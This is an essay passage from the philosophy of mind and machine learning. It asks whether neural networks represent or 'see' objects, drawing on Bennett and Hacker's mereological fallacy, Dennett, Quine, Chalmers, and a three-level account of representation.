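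Whether a network meets a stated criterion of content is an empirical question. Pohl and colleagues show how to quantify some common criteria. They call a neural response sensitive to a feature if it removes most of the uncertainty about that feature, and specific to it if the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response. Suppose a layer has a different state for each of four equally common objects: a cup, a bowl, a lamp and a dog. The uncertainty about whether the object is a cup is 0.81 bits. The layer's state removes all of it, so its sensitivity to cups is 0.81 / 0.81 = 1. But the variation in the state is 2 bits, so its specificity to cups is only 0.81 / 2 = 0.41. Two researchers can agree on both numbers and still disagree about whether the layer represents cups, because one requires specificity and the other doesn't.

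Some criteria are harder to state precisely, especially those that mention a task. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) considers a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food and water, because the rat could climb out over rough walls. A criterion that requires a state to carry "useful" information therefore gives no definite result until someone specifies the task.

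The claim that a network represents cups rather than cup-like patches is partly empirical and partly conceptual. Researchers could cut up photographs of cups and rearrange the pieces, so that the glaze and the curve of the handle are still there but the cup is not. If the network still outputs "cup", it does not need a whole cup. That test would answer the empirical question but leave open the conceptual question of what the network represents. Baker and colleagues point out that scientists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain controls its snap at prey, but still debate whether the content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving objects". Both sides can agree on what triggers the state, what it causes and what frogs have lived on. If they had to describe their disagreement without the word "represents", it is hard to see what would remain in dispute, unless they want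 content to explain something in particular.

People disagree even about what kind of question visual experience raises. Chalmers believes that two people could agree on everything else about a system and still really disagree about whether it is conscious. He reports that Daniel Dennett holds the opposite view, that once we have settled what a system can discriminate and report, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Banning the disputed words can't decide between these views, because both predict that we will run out of other words for the disagreement. For Chalmers this happens because we have reached something basic, and for Dennett because nothing is left to describe.

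Evidence about a model's representations doesn't settle whether the model is conscious. Baker and colleagues mention blindsight, in which people have visual representations that can shape their behaviour but are not conscious. Researchers can test whether a model has the features that a particular theory of consciousness requires, but the result will answer the question only for people who accept that theory.

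### Whether a machine is the kind of thing that sees

Some philosophers would object before the two researchers begin, because they think "the machine sees a cup" misapplies the word "see". They often cite section 281 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where he remarks that we can say only of a human being, and of what resembles or behaves like a living one, that it sees or is blind. Bennett and Hacker (2006) defend this view in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*. They argue that the word gets its meaning from certain behaviour, such as peering at things, moving closer to see better and leaping away from a predator. Seeing is still not just a way of behaving, on their view, since an animal can see something without showing it. They hold that saying an oyster thinks is senseless rather than false, because nothing an oyster could do would count as behaving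 thoughtfully.

Bennett and Hacker mainly criticise neuroscientists for saying that the brain sees, knows or decides. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, because it ascribes to a part what only the whole can have. In their view, an animal's visual cortex doesn't see, just as an aeroplane's engines don't fly. John Searle objected that the brain is a part of a person's body and not of the person, and *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) raises a similar doubt. Bennett and Hacker answer that a man's brain is as much a part of him, the living human being, as his arms and legs are.

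Bennett and Hacker say that ascribing psychological properties to a computer is a mistake, but not a mereological one, because a computer is not part of an animal. We can store information in a computer, as we can in a filing cabinet, but in their view neither remembers anything. The mereological fallacy is more relevant to how people describe the insides of models. If a robot could see a cup, the robot would see it, not its camera or the twelfth layer of its network. Someone who says that an early layer sees the cup and a later one forgets it is describing parts of a machine as if each were an animal.

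Wittgenstein's remark seems to exclude some machines and not others. A program that receives one photograph and outputs one label does nothing that we could call peering or looking again. But a robot that turned its camera towards a noise, moved closer to a cup when the light was poor and picked it up by the handle would do much of what Bennett and Hacker list. The remark requires only a resemblance to a living human being, so it would at least make sense to ask whether the robot sees the cup. Bennett and Hacker would probably want more, since they deny that computers even calculate, on the grounds that calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. But their case against the robot would then depend on what understanding requires, which the remark about behaviour doesn't cover.

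### Stretching the word

Dennett defended the neuroscientists in his reply, *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). Bennett and Hacker quote him as saying that some processes in the brain are enough like guessing and deciding "to warrant stretching ordinary usage". He compares this to the case of a young child who sort of believes that her father is a doctor but doesn't fully understand what a doctor is. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes his approach as explaining behaviour and cognitive abilities by ascribing increasingly simple psychological properties to the brain.

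Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can point to her father when someone asks where the doctor is, and no part of a brain can do anything like that. They add that an explanation in terms of "sort of believing" only sort of explains. However, they do not object to new scientific concepts as such, and they accept that analogies can be fruitful, as when physicists modelled electricity on the flow of water. Much of the dispute is then about whether it is useful to extend a word to new cases, and whether people know which of its usual implications still hold. People say that electricity flows through a wire, for example, without expecting it to leak out of a cut end. If an engineer says that a model sees cups, we likewise need to know which implications hold, such as whether the model could overlook a cup in plain view or tell that the room is too dark to see anything.

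Some evidence suggests that the weaker word "represents" is useful. Bennett and Hacker argue that "to discover a mapping is not to discover a map", because a map needs someone who can read it, knows its conventions and uses it to get about. Othello-GPT partly meets this requirement, because its later processing uses its record of the board. Nobody reads that record as a walker reads a map, but researchers who treated the model's internal state as a record of the board correctly predicted the effects of changing it. Bennett and Hacker could accept all this and reply that it justifies a technical sense of "represents" but does not entitle anyone to say "sees" in the ordinary sense, and that reply seems right.

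W. V. Quine's work casts doubt on whether questions can be sorted into conceptual and empirical. On his view, we test the sentences of a theory against experience together, and no sharp line separates those that are true because of what words mean from those that are true because of how things are. If everybody says without hesitation in fifty years that robots see, people might have discovered that Bennett and Hacker were wrong, or the word "see" might have changed its meaning. A follower of Quine can deny that any fact decides which. Chalmers gives the example of the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but insists that they are fish. Chalmers counts the narrator's disagreement with biologists as verbal, but a follower of Quine could ask what makes it a disagreement about the word "fish" rather than about fish.

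Bennett and Hacker reply that nobody confirms "vixens are female" by the success of zoology, and that mathematicians confirm theorems of calculus by proving them, whatever Newton's mechanics predicts. These examples show that some claims are clearly conceptual, but not that "only what behaves like a living thing can see" is one of them, and it is certainly less obvious than the sentence about vixens. Still, we can sort the five claims without a sharp line between conceptual and empirical. Chalmers presents his ban on words as a rule of thumb that uses clear cases to help with unclear ones, and he allows that someone who regards language as a web with no privileged starting point can still use it. If Quine is right, a claim can be more or less conceptual, and "the rank correlation is 0.77" is still much less conceptual than "a match is enough for shared content".

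### Several concepts of representation

Chalmers suspects that most contested terms in philosophy correspond to several concepts, each useful for a different purpose. "Representation" seems to be such a term. Williams and colleagues note that machine learning researchers sometimes use it for any pattern of activations between input and output, while philosophers reserve it for states whose function is to carry content.

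Baker and colleagues compare how philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science use the term "representation", and they arrange the concepts in three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the system could use. Signals from the retina, for example, carry information about which object is in view, but that information is hard to read without a lot of further processing. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state.

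They place representational similarity analysis at Level 2, because it doesn't test whether either system uses the information. Interventions provide evidence at Level 3. So does stitching, in which researchers feed the activations of one network into the later layers of another and check how well the second network still does its task.

Whether a model represents something can depend on which level of representation is meant. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, the encoder of the video model V-JEPA 2 held information about a ball hidden in a closed box, but the predictor hardly used it. So the model represents the ball at Levels 1 and 2, but mostly not at Level 3. Two researchers who disagree about whether the model represents the ball may both be right if they have different levels in mind.

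The levels also differ in whether they allow for mistakes. Level 1 does not solve the disjunction problem. If cups and lookalikes both produce a state, that state carries information about "a cup or a lookalike", so it is not mistaken when a lookalike produces it. Saying that a model misperceived the candle therefore requires more than Level 1.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each supports different research. They think this variety makes it matter less which level really is representation, at least when the aim is to explain how brains and machines work.

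### Whether one relation does the explaining

A realist about representation can object that we don't usually let researchers' purposes decide what exists. On this view, one of these relations explains what the system does, and the others merely accompany it. The relation that explains is representation, whatever different fields call by that name. Level 3 is the obvious candidate, because information that a system never uses cannot explain its behaviour. Baker and colleagues say that a Level 2 finding shows how a system could work, while Level 3 findings can show how it actually does.

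We use representations to explain several different things. To explain why a frog snapped at a pellet, it helps to say that its brain registered a small dark moving thing, but to explain why frogs have this reflex at all, we have to mention food. These explanations support different contents for the same state, even though the frog uses the state in both. Unused information can matter too. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound. The memory has little effect on what she does now, but it may help to explain how she later learns the language. An engineer who wants to adapt a network to a new task also needs to know what information its states carry, even if the network has never used it. No single relation explains all of this. A realist could still insist that one kind of explanation has the best claim to the word "representation", but by Chalmers's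 test that would be a verbal dispute.

The realist is right that pluralism doesn't make the facts depend on our choices. Once a researcher has said what she wants to explain and which relation is supposed to explain it, whether the network has that relation to cups is an empirical question. Baker and colleagues accept this too. She also can't switch concepts halfway. If she finds that a layer carries information about cups and concludes that the network recognises them, she has drawn a conclusion that requires Level 3 from evidence for Level 1.

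Pluralism about representation also gives us no reason to be pluralists about experience. Baker and colleagues contrast representation in neuroscience with really being in pain, which they treat as a property that an animal either has or lacks. Telling a vet that a dog is in pain at Level 1 but not at Level 3 would not answer the question of whether the dog is in pain. If visual experience is like pain in this respect, then a model either has it or lacks it.
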